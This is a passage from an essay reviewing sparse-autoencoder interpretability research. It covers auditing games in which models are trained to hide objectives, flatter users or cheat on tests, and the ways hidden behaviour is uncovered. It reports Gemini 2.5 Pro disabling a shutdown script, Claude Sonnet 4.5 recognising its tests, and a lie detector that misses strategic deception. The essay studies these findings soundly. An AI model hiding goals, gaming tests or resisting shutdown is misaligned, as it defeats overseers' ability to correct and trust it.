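The team also hid ten texts with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model that read the texts in one batch found the combinations when the texts were in some orders but missed them in others.

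In the training data for a model called Tulu-3, the SAE method linked mathematical prompts to a latent for "hope" in the answers. The language-model method had not found this link. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to say this, and also said it in response to some coding questions.

A later comparison was less favourable to SAEs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) built a better version of the rival method. In their version, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the method then groups similar differences and summarises each group. On 1,000 prompts from real users, its hypotheses were about as accurate, widely applicable and interesting as those from an adapted version of Jiang and colleagues' SAE method.

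Kempf and colleagues also criticised the earlier measure of success, the difference in how often a property appears between the two models' answers. Suppose one property appears in exactly one answer of every pair, and 55% of the time that answer is the first model's. Another property appears in a tenth of pairs, and only in the first model's answer. Both give a difference of ten percentage points, although the second property identifies the model perfectly whenever it appears and the first is barely better than chance.

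The two methods detected different changes. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language-model method reported more tables and the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the SAE method explicitly reported an increase in mathematical notation. In another experiment, only the language-model method detected that the average length of a finetuned model's answers had fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

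Neither method revealed that researchers had trained one model to assume its user was female. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out this assumption, and neither method used the model's internals. Access to its activations might have helped, but this experiment did not test that.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of studying how a model changed while it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. One method looked for SAE latents that became more or less common during training, and used a language model to group related ones. The other read the transcripts more directly, using language models to summarise them in stages and propose hypotheses from the summaries.

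To test a hypothesis, the team showed a language model two short extracts and asked which came from earlier in training. Knowing the hypothesis significantly improved the model's answers for 26 of 29 hypotheses from groups of latents, 9 of 20 from single latents and 3 of 14 from summaries. Yet three developers of the training environment, who did not know where each hypothesis came from, rated those from summaries as the most helpful, with an average of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for groups of latents and 0.63 for single latents.

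The extracts were only 250 tokens long, which probably favoured the SAE, because a passage that short can show a model's habit of correcting itself in mid-thought but usually not a long-term strategy. The developers' ratings are not decisive either, because the team's user studies suggested that hypotheses from both sources could seem helpful and still harm people's understanding.

### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

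For AI safety, the more important kind of discovery is finding a model's hidden goals or habits. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published an auditing game in which four teams searched a model for an objective. The researchers had trained the model to have this objective, then trained it not to reveal it. Three teams found the objective. Smith and colleagues cited this work when they said they were still excited about using SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour.

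The score does not show how much SAEs contributed, because they were one of several techniques in the study. Marks later pointed out that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact words, had turned out to be a good alternative. Marks concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than the team had realised. But semantic search requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

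An auditing game is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the secret cannot play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

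The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool. The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and gave the agent descriptions of the most active latents, after another language model had filtered out incoherent sets.

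With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the model under investigation had to continue plain text, 53.2% when it had to write the user's next message, and 51.6% when it had to complete an answer that began with chosen words. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

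Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, and the agent investigated one of them 16 times. With chat alone, it discovered the scepticism once. With the SAE, which turned up latents for AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded eight times. But three other tools raised the number to 14 or 15.

The agent sometimes failed to follow a good lead from the SAE. In one case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE revealed latents for competitive programming formats, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have done better, so the weak result may be partly due to the agent, although it used other tools well.

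Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where they trained models to keep secrets, such as the user's gender. SAEs generally helped another model guess the secret, but writing the first words of the secret-keeping model's answer worked better. They suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations would then contain little for an SAE to find.

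Questioning the models didn't fully solve the problem either. On the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. The researchers had also deliberately trained these behaviours into the models, using narrow training. Behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse, and it isn't clear which tools would work best on it.

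### Tracing a computation

The second success that Peng and colleagues cite is Anthropic's circuit tracing, which researchers use to study how a model produces an answer. It uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but use one layer's activations to predict the output of a later layer. Their latents can therefore represent steps in the model's computation, and researchers can trace which latents contribute to which others.

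In one example, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". As soon as the model finished the first line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. This suggests that the model had chosen the rhyme before it began the second line. Experiments in which the researchers intervened on the model supported this explanation.

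When the model added 36 and 59, one latent represented a units digit of 5 and another a sum of about 40 and about 50. Together they led to 95. Few people would have guessed this method and trained a probe to look for it. The latents also had to be precise. If the "rabbit" latent had responded to all animals, it could not have shown that the model planned this particular rhyme.

Such experiments need careful controls. An edit to the latents can change the model's behaviour in an unintended way if the researcher replaces the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, because this also deletes whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change:

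h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original activation, z and z′ are the latents before and after the edit, and the columns of D are their directions.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated a second problem that can arise even with this precaution. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first tracks a concept, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the answer but is normally zero. A researcher copies the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from an input with the concept, whose activation is (1, 0), to an input without it, whose activation is (0, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5). The second number is no longer zero, so the answer changes. Because the model never normally uses this route, the change doesn't show how the model works.

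This is a reason to want several kinds of evidence for a proposed circuit, but it does not show that the account of the rhyme is wrong. Circuit tracing remains the example that is hardest to replace by clustering or by questioning the model, since a model may not be able to report how it adds. DeepMind's researchers also saw promise in it. One of them particularly liked that Anthropic accepted some manual adjustment of the latents in the papers, which suggested that it no longer expected the latents to be the model's true units. Conmy called the work exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before it would make a practical difference to safety.

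### Removing a cue that no data isolates

Marks guessed that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. Marks thinks most of the remaining value comes from overseeing how a model thinks when no available data separate the unwanted part of its thinking from the rest.

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise professions from short biographies, and every nurse in its training data is a woman and every professor a man. The classifier may learn to detect gender instead, which works perfectly on these data. Adding biographies of male nurses and female professors would solve the problem. Without them, a gender probe doesn't help, because any direction that separates the women from the men also separates the nurses from the professors. Subtracting that direction could remove information about profession as well as gender.

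Marks and colleagues had developed SHIFT, a method that uses a person's judgement in place of the missing data. The person reads descriptions of the latents that the classifier relies on and switches off those that concern gender. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of job biographies. Marks was not sure that interpretability was useful for discovering the gender cue, but was impressed that SHIFT could remove it without labelled examples that isolated gender, which almost no other technique could do.

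A much simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, later did well on the same task. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. But deleting words works here because particular words reveal gender. Marks's harder example is a model that might be telling people either what it believes or what it thinks they believe. Both behaviours produce the same answer whenever people are right, and no list of words distinguishes them.

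Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. This objection is convincing for the biographies, because a language model can write biographies of male nurses for a fraction of a cent each. It is weaker for the model whose answers might just be what people want to hear. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need questions that the model answers correctly and people answer incorrectly, and some way of knowing the correct answers themselves.

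Marks has identified a problem that SAEs might be unusually well suited to, but the biographies experiment is weak evidence that they can solve it. Someone using an SAE has to find every latent that carries the cue, and absorption can hide part of the cue in latents with unrelated descriptions. SAEBench tests whether SAEs can solve the problem, but Chanin found that its test could rank ordinary SAEs above a perfect one.

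### Whether the distinction sorts the results

The division between known and unknown concepts fits the failures of SAEs at probing, steering and unlearning, but not their results on hidden behaviours. Hidden behaviours are unknown concepts, yet simpler tools found them more often than SAEs did.

SAEs have also done well with known concepts. Jiang and colleagues used SAEs to search for texts with a property the user describes, and the SAEs matched or beat other methods on most test collections. When the user asked for text in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a passage about loops, while the SAE returned a passage that repeated itself. Peng and colleagues allow for such successes, since they claim only that SAEs are especially good at discovery.

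The biographies are another awkward case, because gender is a known concept there and the SAE's possible advantage comes from the lack of suitable labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues offer a more flexible explanation, in which an SAE's usefulness depends on what the task requires, what information each method receives and which alternative the SAE is compared with. Without labelled examples, a researcher cannot train a probe, so the main alternative is a language model that reads the texts or puts questions to the model that wrote them. Language models are often good at this, which would explain why SAEs do not win every test of discovery.

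Even if the distinction worked perfectly, a critic could still think the field had put too much effort into SAEs. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a critic might say the most important problems involve acting on concepts people already know, such as steering a model away from deception.

### Counting the cost of training

In the exchange on X that Marks copied, Nanda said that most of the appealing uses of SAEs were in discovery, and leaned towards thinking discovery should be the field's central focus. A more doubtful colleague of Nanda's compared SAEs to clustering and other ways of finding patterns without labels, and thought it unclear whether SAEs led to better hypotheses than methods that don't require access to the model's activations or a large upfront investment.

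The cost depends on the kind of SAE. Movva and colleagues trained theirs on the texts they wanted to study, and the whole analysis of the speeches took 18 minutes. Jiang and colleagues counted the tokens each method used, but this left out the training of the SAE they used, which the company Goodfire had already trained on Llama 3.3 70B. If such an SAE cost $50,000 to train and reduced the cost of an analysis from $100 to $20, it would pay for itself after 625 analyses. It could easily reach that number if many people used it to read texts from any source.

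The defence is weaker for audits of new models, because an SAE trained on one model may not suit the next. AuditBench avoided training a new SAE by using Goodfire's existing one on further-trained versions of the same Llama model, but that SAE could not have learned any concepts that the extra training added. A company auditing its own new model would have to train an SAE for it or accept a worse one, whereas it could reuse a set of prompts immediately.

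Researchers have compared SAEs with clustering on labelled text, with transcript summaries on Diplomacy games, and with questioning the model on models that have hidden behaviours. Circuit tracing has not been compared in this way with another method for discovering how a model reaches an answer. No one seems to have compared these tools at finding a harmful habit that a model developed by itself, while counting the full cost of training a large SAE.

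## Whether the field invested too much

SAEs have some real uses, so the charge of over-investment is about how much effort they deserved. Critics may mean that the investment was unwise given what researchers knew at the time, or only that it turned out badly. It did turn out badly for anyone who expected SAEs to recover a model's true features. When Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data, three found fewer than a tenth of the true features. Or critics may mean that the last researchers to take up SAEs would have contributed more elsewhere, even if the first ones chose well.

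Smith and colleagues' speculation about over-investment was about the level of effort in March 2025, so someone can agree with them without thinking that Bricken or Cunningham made a mistake in 2023.

### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose five groups of 20 researchers are each deciding whether to spend a year on a new method. The method has a one in four chance of being a breakthrough, and otherwise it is just a useful tool. Each group that joins adds half as much as the group before it, because earlier groups take the easiest problems. A group that works on something else produces 10 units of value.

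| Group | Value added if a breakthrough | Value added if a useful tool | Expected value | Value elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 8 | 26 | 10 |
| Second | 40 | 4 | 13 | 10 |
| Third | 20 | 2 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Fourth | 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Fifth | 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 10 |

The first two groups should join and the other three should not. The expected total is 69 units if only the first two join, and about 50 if all five do. The programme as a whole still looks defensible with all five, because they would produce the same amount elsewhere. An optimist who put the chance of a breakthrough at three in four would add only a third group.

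If the method turns out to be just a useful tool, even the first group produces 8 units instead of 10, although it made the right choice. A disappointing result therefore doesn't show that the early researchers chose badly.

Timing also matters, because an early test can redirect groups that have not yet committed. If the other four groups could wait for the first to learn which kind of method it was, all four would go elsewhere after bad news, and the second and third would join after good news. The expected total would then be 76, ignoring any loss from the delay.

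Research doesn't always have diminishing returns. A method may need a large training run or shared tools before anyone can use it properly, and the fifth group to work on it may be the one that fixes it. But Gemma Scope had supplied shared tools by the end of July 2024, so this argument is weaker for researchers who joined later to design slightly better SAEs.

The first researchers' bet on SAEs looks reasonable. In a public conversation with Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research in March 2025, Nanda recalled having thought, about a year earlier, that there was a "decent chance" SAEs were a really big deal (Nanda, 2025, *White-box Methods for AI Control*). Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that it had been right to see how far ambitious interpretability could go, even though it had not gone very well. People tend to judge their own decisions kindly, but the evidence from 2023 supports this one, because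 two groups had independently found interpretable latents and at least one latent had reappeared in a second model. Whether SAEs were still a good bet in late 2024 depends on what other projects a researcher could have chosen and what they could have known at the time.

### What else was available

Researchers could have put more work into linear probes in 2023, but probes would not have given them what they most wanted from SAEs, a way to find concepts that nobody had named. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are much older than mechanistic interpretability and are now "shovel ready" for detecting misuse. A company can also cut the cost of monitoring with a second language model about a hundredfold by running a probe on everything and sending that model only the most suspicious 1%. Cunningham, whose group had published one of the two original SAE papers, later showed at Anthropic that probes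 work on leading models for risks such as help with biological weapons.

Hendrycks prefers a top-down approach. The essay in AI Frontiers compares AI models to other complex systems such as the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. It argues that interpretability researchers should likewise start with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks and others call representation engineering. The essay credits this approach with making models more honest, more resistant to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. The original representation engineering paper appeared in October 2023, the same month as "Towards Monosemanticity", so anyone who chose a project in 2024 could have read both.

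Top-down methods have done well since then. Difference in means, a simple top-down method, beat SAEs at both steering and detection in AxBench, and a direction from one pair of prompts did at least as well as SAEs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another study, members of Nanda's team and their collaborators found that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, and that removing it makes the model comply. The essay's list of successes is less persuasive, because it comes from people who developed the approach and includes no comparisons with other methods. RMU, the unlearning method whose effects other researchers largely reversed, belongs to the same line of work. Still, steering is the clearest case of an alternative that was available, took little compute and was at least as good at some of the jobs people wanted SAEs for.

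Researchers can also study a model's behaviour without looking inside it, by changing the prompt, reading its written reasoning or choosing the first words of its answer. Nanda's team describes an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal. The model had been told it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when its instructions were to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They had expected to need more elaborate tools, but stopped because the simple ones had worked.

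Much of this work was impossible in 2023, when models did not reason at length before answering. Nanda's team adds that models hardly showed awareness of being tested before 2025. But prompting was available all along, and the field neglected such methods. In the conversation with Clymer, Nanda said the comparison between teams with and without SAEs in the auditing game run by Marks and colleagues was a bit unfair, because researchers had spent a year getting good at SAEs but not at debugging models from the outside. Some of the advantage that SAEs had in early tests may therefore have come from the investment in them.

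Weight decomposition tries to separate the operations a model performs by breaking up its weights, whereas an SAE breaks up its activations. According to Garriga-Alonso, Sharkey's group turned to it after giving up on SAEs. The method came partly from what researchers learned by working on SAEs, as did the transcoders used in circuit tracing, so it was not a finished alternative that they passed over in 2023.

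Researchers could also have studied individual neurons. Nanda told Clymer that he used to want principled techniques so much that he avoided flawed but practical ones, such as reading neurons instead of training an SAE. He thought reading neurons would often fail but would sometimes work well enough.

There is therefore good evidence for the fourth premise of the charge, that better uses of the effort were available, in the case of researchers who wanted to detect or steer towards concepts they could name. The evidence is much weaker for those who wanted to discover concepts or trace computations, because the alternatives, weight decomposition and good black-box audits, mostly came later.

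### The warnings of 2024

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, who had written a long series of posts urging interpretability researchers to build tools that engineers could use, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. When the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet appeared later that month, Casper judged that it had done three of the ten things on the list. He scored it by adding 1 − p for each thing the paper did and subtracting p for each thing it did not do, where p was the probability he had given. This simplifies to

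score = number of things done − sum of the probabilities

The score was −0.74, so the probabilities added up to 3.74. Casper had expected nearly four of the ten and got three, a small shortfall. The more serious complaint was about which ones were missing, because Anthropic had found latents related to safety but had not shown that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could.

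One reader asked whether Anthropic's steering examples counted as a practical task. Casper replied that the company should choose a set of changes to a model in advance, use SAEs to make them, and compare the results with finetuning and other methods. He admitted that the comparison would be awkward because SAEs need so much computing before anyone can use them. Wu and colleagues published a similar comparison, AxBench, several months later, in early 2025, and SAEs did badly.

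Other replies defended Anthropic, arguing that it was important to find out whether the method worked on large models, because it might have got worse with size. One commenter pointed out that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests but not the scaling experiment. This is a good argument for what Anthropic did, but Anthropic's decision left the comparisons to others, and most outside researchers had no good SAEs for a capable model until DeepMind released Gemma Scope that summer.

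A policy memo linked to the investment firm a16z had claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Casper thought Anthropic's publicity had contributed to such claims. A reader blamed a16z instead, because Olah had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained. Casper called this basically fair but still thought companies should write in ways that are harder to misuse.

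Three months later, a commenter on Smith's essay about the strong feature hypothesis worried more broadly that researchers were trying to "cash in" too early on methods with known flaws and putting too much effort into the same approach. The commenter wanted large companies to start more varied teams and funders to support people outside the mainstream. In the same discussion, Smith wrote that if models had a true set of features, sufficiently wide SAEs should converge on it, but that he knew of no evidence that they did, even in toy models.

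Smith later admitted that he had hedged to avoid publishing a post called "here's why SAEs are doomed". He also thought his politeness showed how many readers he had expected to hold the view he was criticising. So in August 2024, at least one researcher on a leading SAE team had stronger doubts than a newcomer could have learned from his published argument. The problems were easier to hear about by the end of the year, since Nanda promised to cover the biggest ones in a conference talk.

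Critics warn about almost every popular method, so a warning alone proves little. Casper's warning carried more weight because it came with a test. The commenter's argument against concentrating on one method did not depend on SAEs failing, since doing so is risky even when the method is promising.

Researchers could also have learned from other interpretability methods that convincing pictures and labels can mislead them. Hendrycks's essay describes saliency maps, which are supposed to show the parts of an image that matter most to a model. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random language models follows the same idea.

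But the results in late 2024 were mixed, even for someone who had taken every warning seriously. Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiments were discouraging, while in Anthropic's first tests of classifiers for questions about biological weapons, SAEs seemed to have an advantage on translated prompts. Researchers had good reason to run more tests, but not to assume that SAEs would outperform other methods.

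### DeepMind's account of its mistakes

In December 2025, Nanda's team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and progressed much more slowly than it could have. It had judged its SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents, rather than by whether they helped with a task.

In the six months after "Towards Monosemanticity", researchers doing this work found that they could train SAEs on larger models without problems, and they designed SAEs with lower reconstruction errors. But the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable account of any activation. Perfect reconstruction was never realistic, and nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error meant.

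The goals of Google DeepMind's team help explain this, because researchers could scale up and study SAEs without comparing them with other methods.

The team now recommends what it calls proxy tasks. A researcher starts with a real goal, such as finding hidden goals in powerful future models, and chooses a task that is possible today and that measures progress towards the real goal. The auditing game is one example. A proxy task is good only if success at it would convince the researcher that they had made progress on the real goal. Tests of understanding can qualify too, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively.

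The team says it should have found out sooner what SAEs could do, but not that it should never have worked on them, which is a smaller admission than some critics would like. In the invented example, the equivalent mistake is sending in the later groups before the first one has anything useful to report.

The tests took little compute compared with training the SAEs, since DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment used fewer than 9,000 prompts. This is the strongest evidence for the fifth premise, that researchers could have judged the investment at the time. But an early test would have been easier to dismiss. In early 2024, a researcher whose SAE lost to a probe could have blamed the SAE for being too small or badly trained. Even in 2025, Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data before they believed their own result. Earlier tests would probably have slowed investment in SAEs without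 settling whether they were useful.

### The case for patience

A method that performs worse than simpler ones may still deserve years of work. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that excellent techniques often start out much worse than established ones, which have had far more effort put into them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives several examples of fields that people dismissed too early, including neural networks, which researchers once mocked as a dead end, and reinforcement learning, which was deeply unfashionable until 2022. Having seen this happen, Potts is wary of steering people away from a topic that might turn out to be important.

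Such lists include only ideas that later succeeded, because people forget most of the ideas that were rightly dismissed. Neural networks were also in commercial use long before they became dominant. In the 1990s, for example, banks used them to read handwritten cheques. This fits Nanda's view that something that will be very useful in two years is probably already useful for something.

Potts also grants that, as of August 2025, interpretability had no convincing success in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed the behaviour and the company changed the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by looking at the model's activations. Potts says that anyone whose livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks should rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and should invest seriously in interpretability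 for when such tests begin to fail. A few weeks later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this situation because it recognised its tests, but a simple steering direction was enough to address the problem.

Richard Ngo, replying to Nanda's team, raised a deeper objection. He thinks that researchers who ask how their work will be useful within ten years will avoid the questions that lead to the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before working out the theories, so a funder who required such a prediction would have rejected them both.

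*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar argument using the history of glass. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, used their finest glass for spectacles, which were very useful. Galileo used Murano glass to build telescopes, and the Venetian senators doubled his salary because the telescopes let them see distant ships hours earlier. He also looked at the sky, though there was no practical reason to, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he was already trying to work out whether the Earth went round the Sun. Bau agreed and changed the text.

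The corrected story is more helpful because it describes someone with an important question and a new way to answer it. Researchers who trained the first SAEs were in a similar position to Galileo when he looked at Jupiter. Those who later spent months on slightly better reconstructions were more like opticians improving a lens without asking what people would look at through it.

Ngo's argument also supports following curiosity more than it supports putting so many people on one method. If nobody can tell in advance which idea will succeed, a field should spread its people across many ideas. If everyone in interpretability had followed their own curiosity, the field would probably have been more varied in 2024 than it was.

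Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March 2025 post, disagreed with Ngo more directly. He thinks that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that such work can greatly reduce the risks from AI even if nobody solves the whole problem. Ngo worries that it succeeds only by luck. Neither offers data, and they disagree partly about how much scientific understanding safety will require.

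### Ambitious research after sparse autoencoders

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) makes the most detailed case for continuing to try to understand neural networks fully. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compares less ambitious approaches to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. He says this can give a misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger quickly exposes assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. He also thinks people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters if future systems are very different from today's.

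Gao argues that ambitious work does have ways of measuring progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained over 1,500 channels, and it left out another major part of the network. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is not exact, because his team trained new models to have simple circuits instead of explaining an existing model.

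Gao also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has proposed. He thinks this shows there is plenty of room to improve, though a sceptic could take it to mean that full understanding is far away. One commenter doubted that full understanding was possible at all, because models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind, and any unexplained part might invalidate an answer.

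This argument strongly supports ambitious research but only weakly supports the amount of SAE research in 2024. Gao's own approach is closer to changing how models are built, another of the routes Elhage and colleagues described, than to extracting features from finished models. He also lists weight decomposition and circuit tracing as promising. Someone could accept everything he says and still think that researchers who shared his ambition had spent too much of their time on SAEs.

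A more direct defence is that ambitious programmes produce useful tools along the way. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that colleagues make this argument to him, pointing out that SAEs, which he agrees are useful, came from the ambitious approach. He disagrees with their priorities but called their view fairly reasonable.

SAE research has had unplanned benefits. Two researchers supervised by Nanda's team, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, were using SAEs to study why models make things up when they unexpectedly found latents that indicate whether a model can recall facts about the person or thing under discussion. By steering with these latents, they could make a model invent facts when it would otherwise decline to answer, or make it say "I don't know" to easy questions. This finding was valuable and depended on using SAEs, but it didn't require dozens of other people to keep redesigning them.

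Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic also works largely by following its curiosity. According to Nanda's team, the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Researchers on another project spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction that seemed to represent it. They asked only afterwards whether strengthening this direction would make the model harder to manipulate. Nanda's team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started with a task.

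The team thinks most researchers should be more careful than Lindsey's team, which has unusually good judgement and gets to study new models before almost anyone else. It usually advises researchers to explore for about two weeks and then look for a task that could show whether the finding is real. Its members disagree about how much open-ended research the field needs, and they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

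### What patience can and cannot justify

Some defenders say that SAEs or similar methods will match probes in a year and be dramatically better a year after that, so critics are giving up too soon. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this could be true but is "kind of an unfalsifiable position". He had already told Clymer that it is very hard to show that a technique isn't worth pursuing, because someone might find a "magic tweak" tomorrow that fixes it.

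The argument for patience would apply equally to any method in any year, so it can't settle how many people should work on SAEs. Defenders could make it testable by saying how quickly they expect the gap to close. So far, newer designs have brought no clear improvement in Kantamneni and colleagues' probing tests, but Matryoshka SAEs have greatly reduced absorption. Patience therefore seems more justified for work on a known flaw like absorption than for the hope that SAEs will soon overtake probes at what probes do best.

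The pragmatic approach relies on proxy tasks, which can also mislead researchers. Nanda's team describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model reasoning that it should now lie. This detector could get a perfect score on a test and still miss every strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's new approach, identifies misleading proxies as the approach's main risk. The more researchers optimise for a task, the more likely it is to drift away from the goal it was meant to represent.

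A commenter on the team's post argued that even an honest comparison on current models could favour the method that will stop working first. Today's models often reveal secrets if a researcher writes the incriminating first words of their answer. Smarter models may recognise this trick, and methods that read activations might then do better. The commenter suggested training models to recognise the trick before testing them. This is a serious limitation of the comparisons in which SAEs lost, since all of them used models available at the time.

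In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argues that the field now judges research by two standards, whether it helps people understand models and whether it improves a measured result, and that the second will displace the first. Looking inside a model takes extra work, which puts research that does so at a disadvantage against methods that don't. If researchers continue only the projects that beat those methods, they may drop work that taught them something real. yogesh would prefer that people commit to one aim or the other.

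These objections are a good reason to use several tasks and to continue some research that can't yet be evaluated by any task. They don't justify the way researchers measured SAEs in 2024, because reconstruction error was also a proxy, and nobody had shown that it was connected to anything people wanted. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which responds to both Nanda's team and Gao, says that each side is right about something important and has missed something. It agrees with the pragmatists that progress requires grounding in actual behaviour and data.

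### Whether the reaction has gone too far

Garriga-Alonso says people now tell him SAEs don't work and imply that he should work on something else. He thinks SAEs "kind of work" already and are the best attempt so far to break a model's thinking into concepts, although they did not help with his own research, which used small networks he could study by hand.

He concedes that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variation in activations, but points out that researchers can still use them to study circuits by keeping the unexplained remainder as a separate part of the circuit. If this part matters a great deal to a behaviour, the SAE has missed something relevant. If it hardly matters, the latents give a fair account of that behaviour. Researchers can therefore tell which behaviours an SAE fails to capture fully, which they can't learn from reconstruction error averaged over all text.

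Garriga-Alonso also lists improvements he would like people to try. An SAE could use earlier tokens to determine which latents should be active. Researchers could keep adding latents and discard the ones that don't help. They could also replace the assumption that features are directions with a theory in which features are points between typical examples. These ideas are good reasons for some groups to keep working on SAEs, but they are untested, and we can't infer from them how many groups should do so.

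He could be right that the field overcorrected even if it had previously over-invested, since the two claims are about different years. Nanda, who helped cause the reaction, told 80,000 Hours that the field had already "corrected a fair bit". Probes had repeatedly outperformed SAEs, but Nanda's team notes an exception. Nguyen and colleagues found that SAEs seemed better than probes at detecting personal information, although they did worse when all the text was in English. Someone who had heard only that SAEs don't work would have had little reason to try this.

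Researchers as a whole do not seem to have abandoned SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey includes more studies from 2026 than from any earlier year. But the mix of people doing the work may have changed, because DeepMind and Anthropic have both turned to other priorities. Those companies are among the few that can train SAEs on the most capable models, so SAE research on those models could become scarce even as the total number of papers keeps growing.
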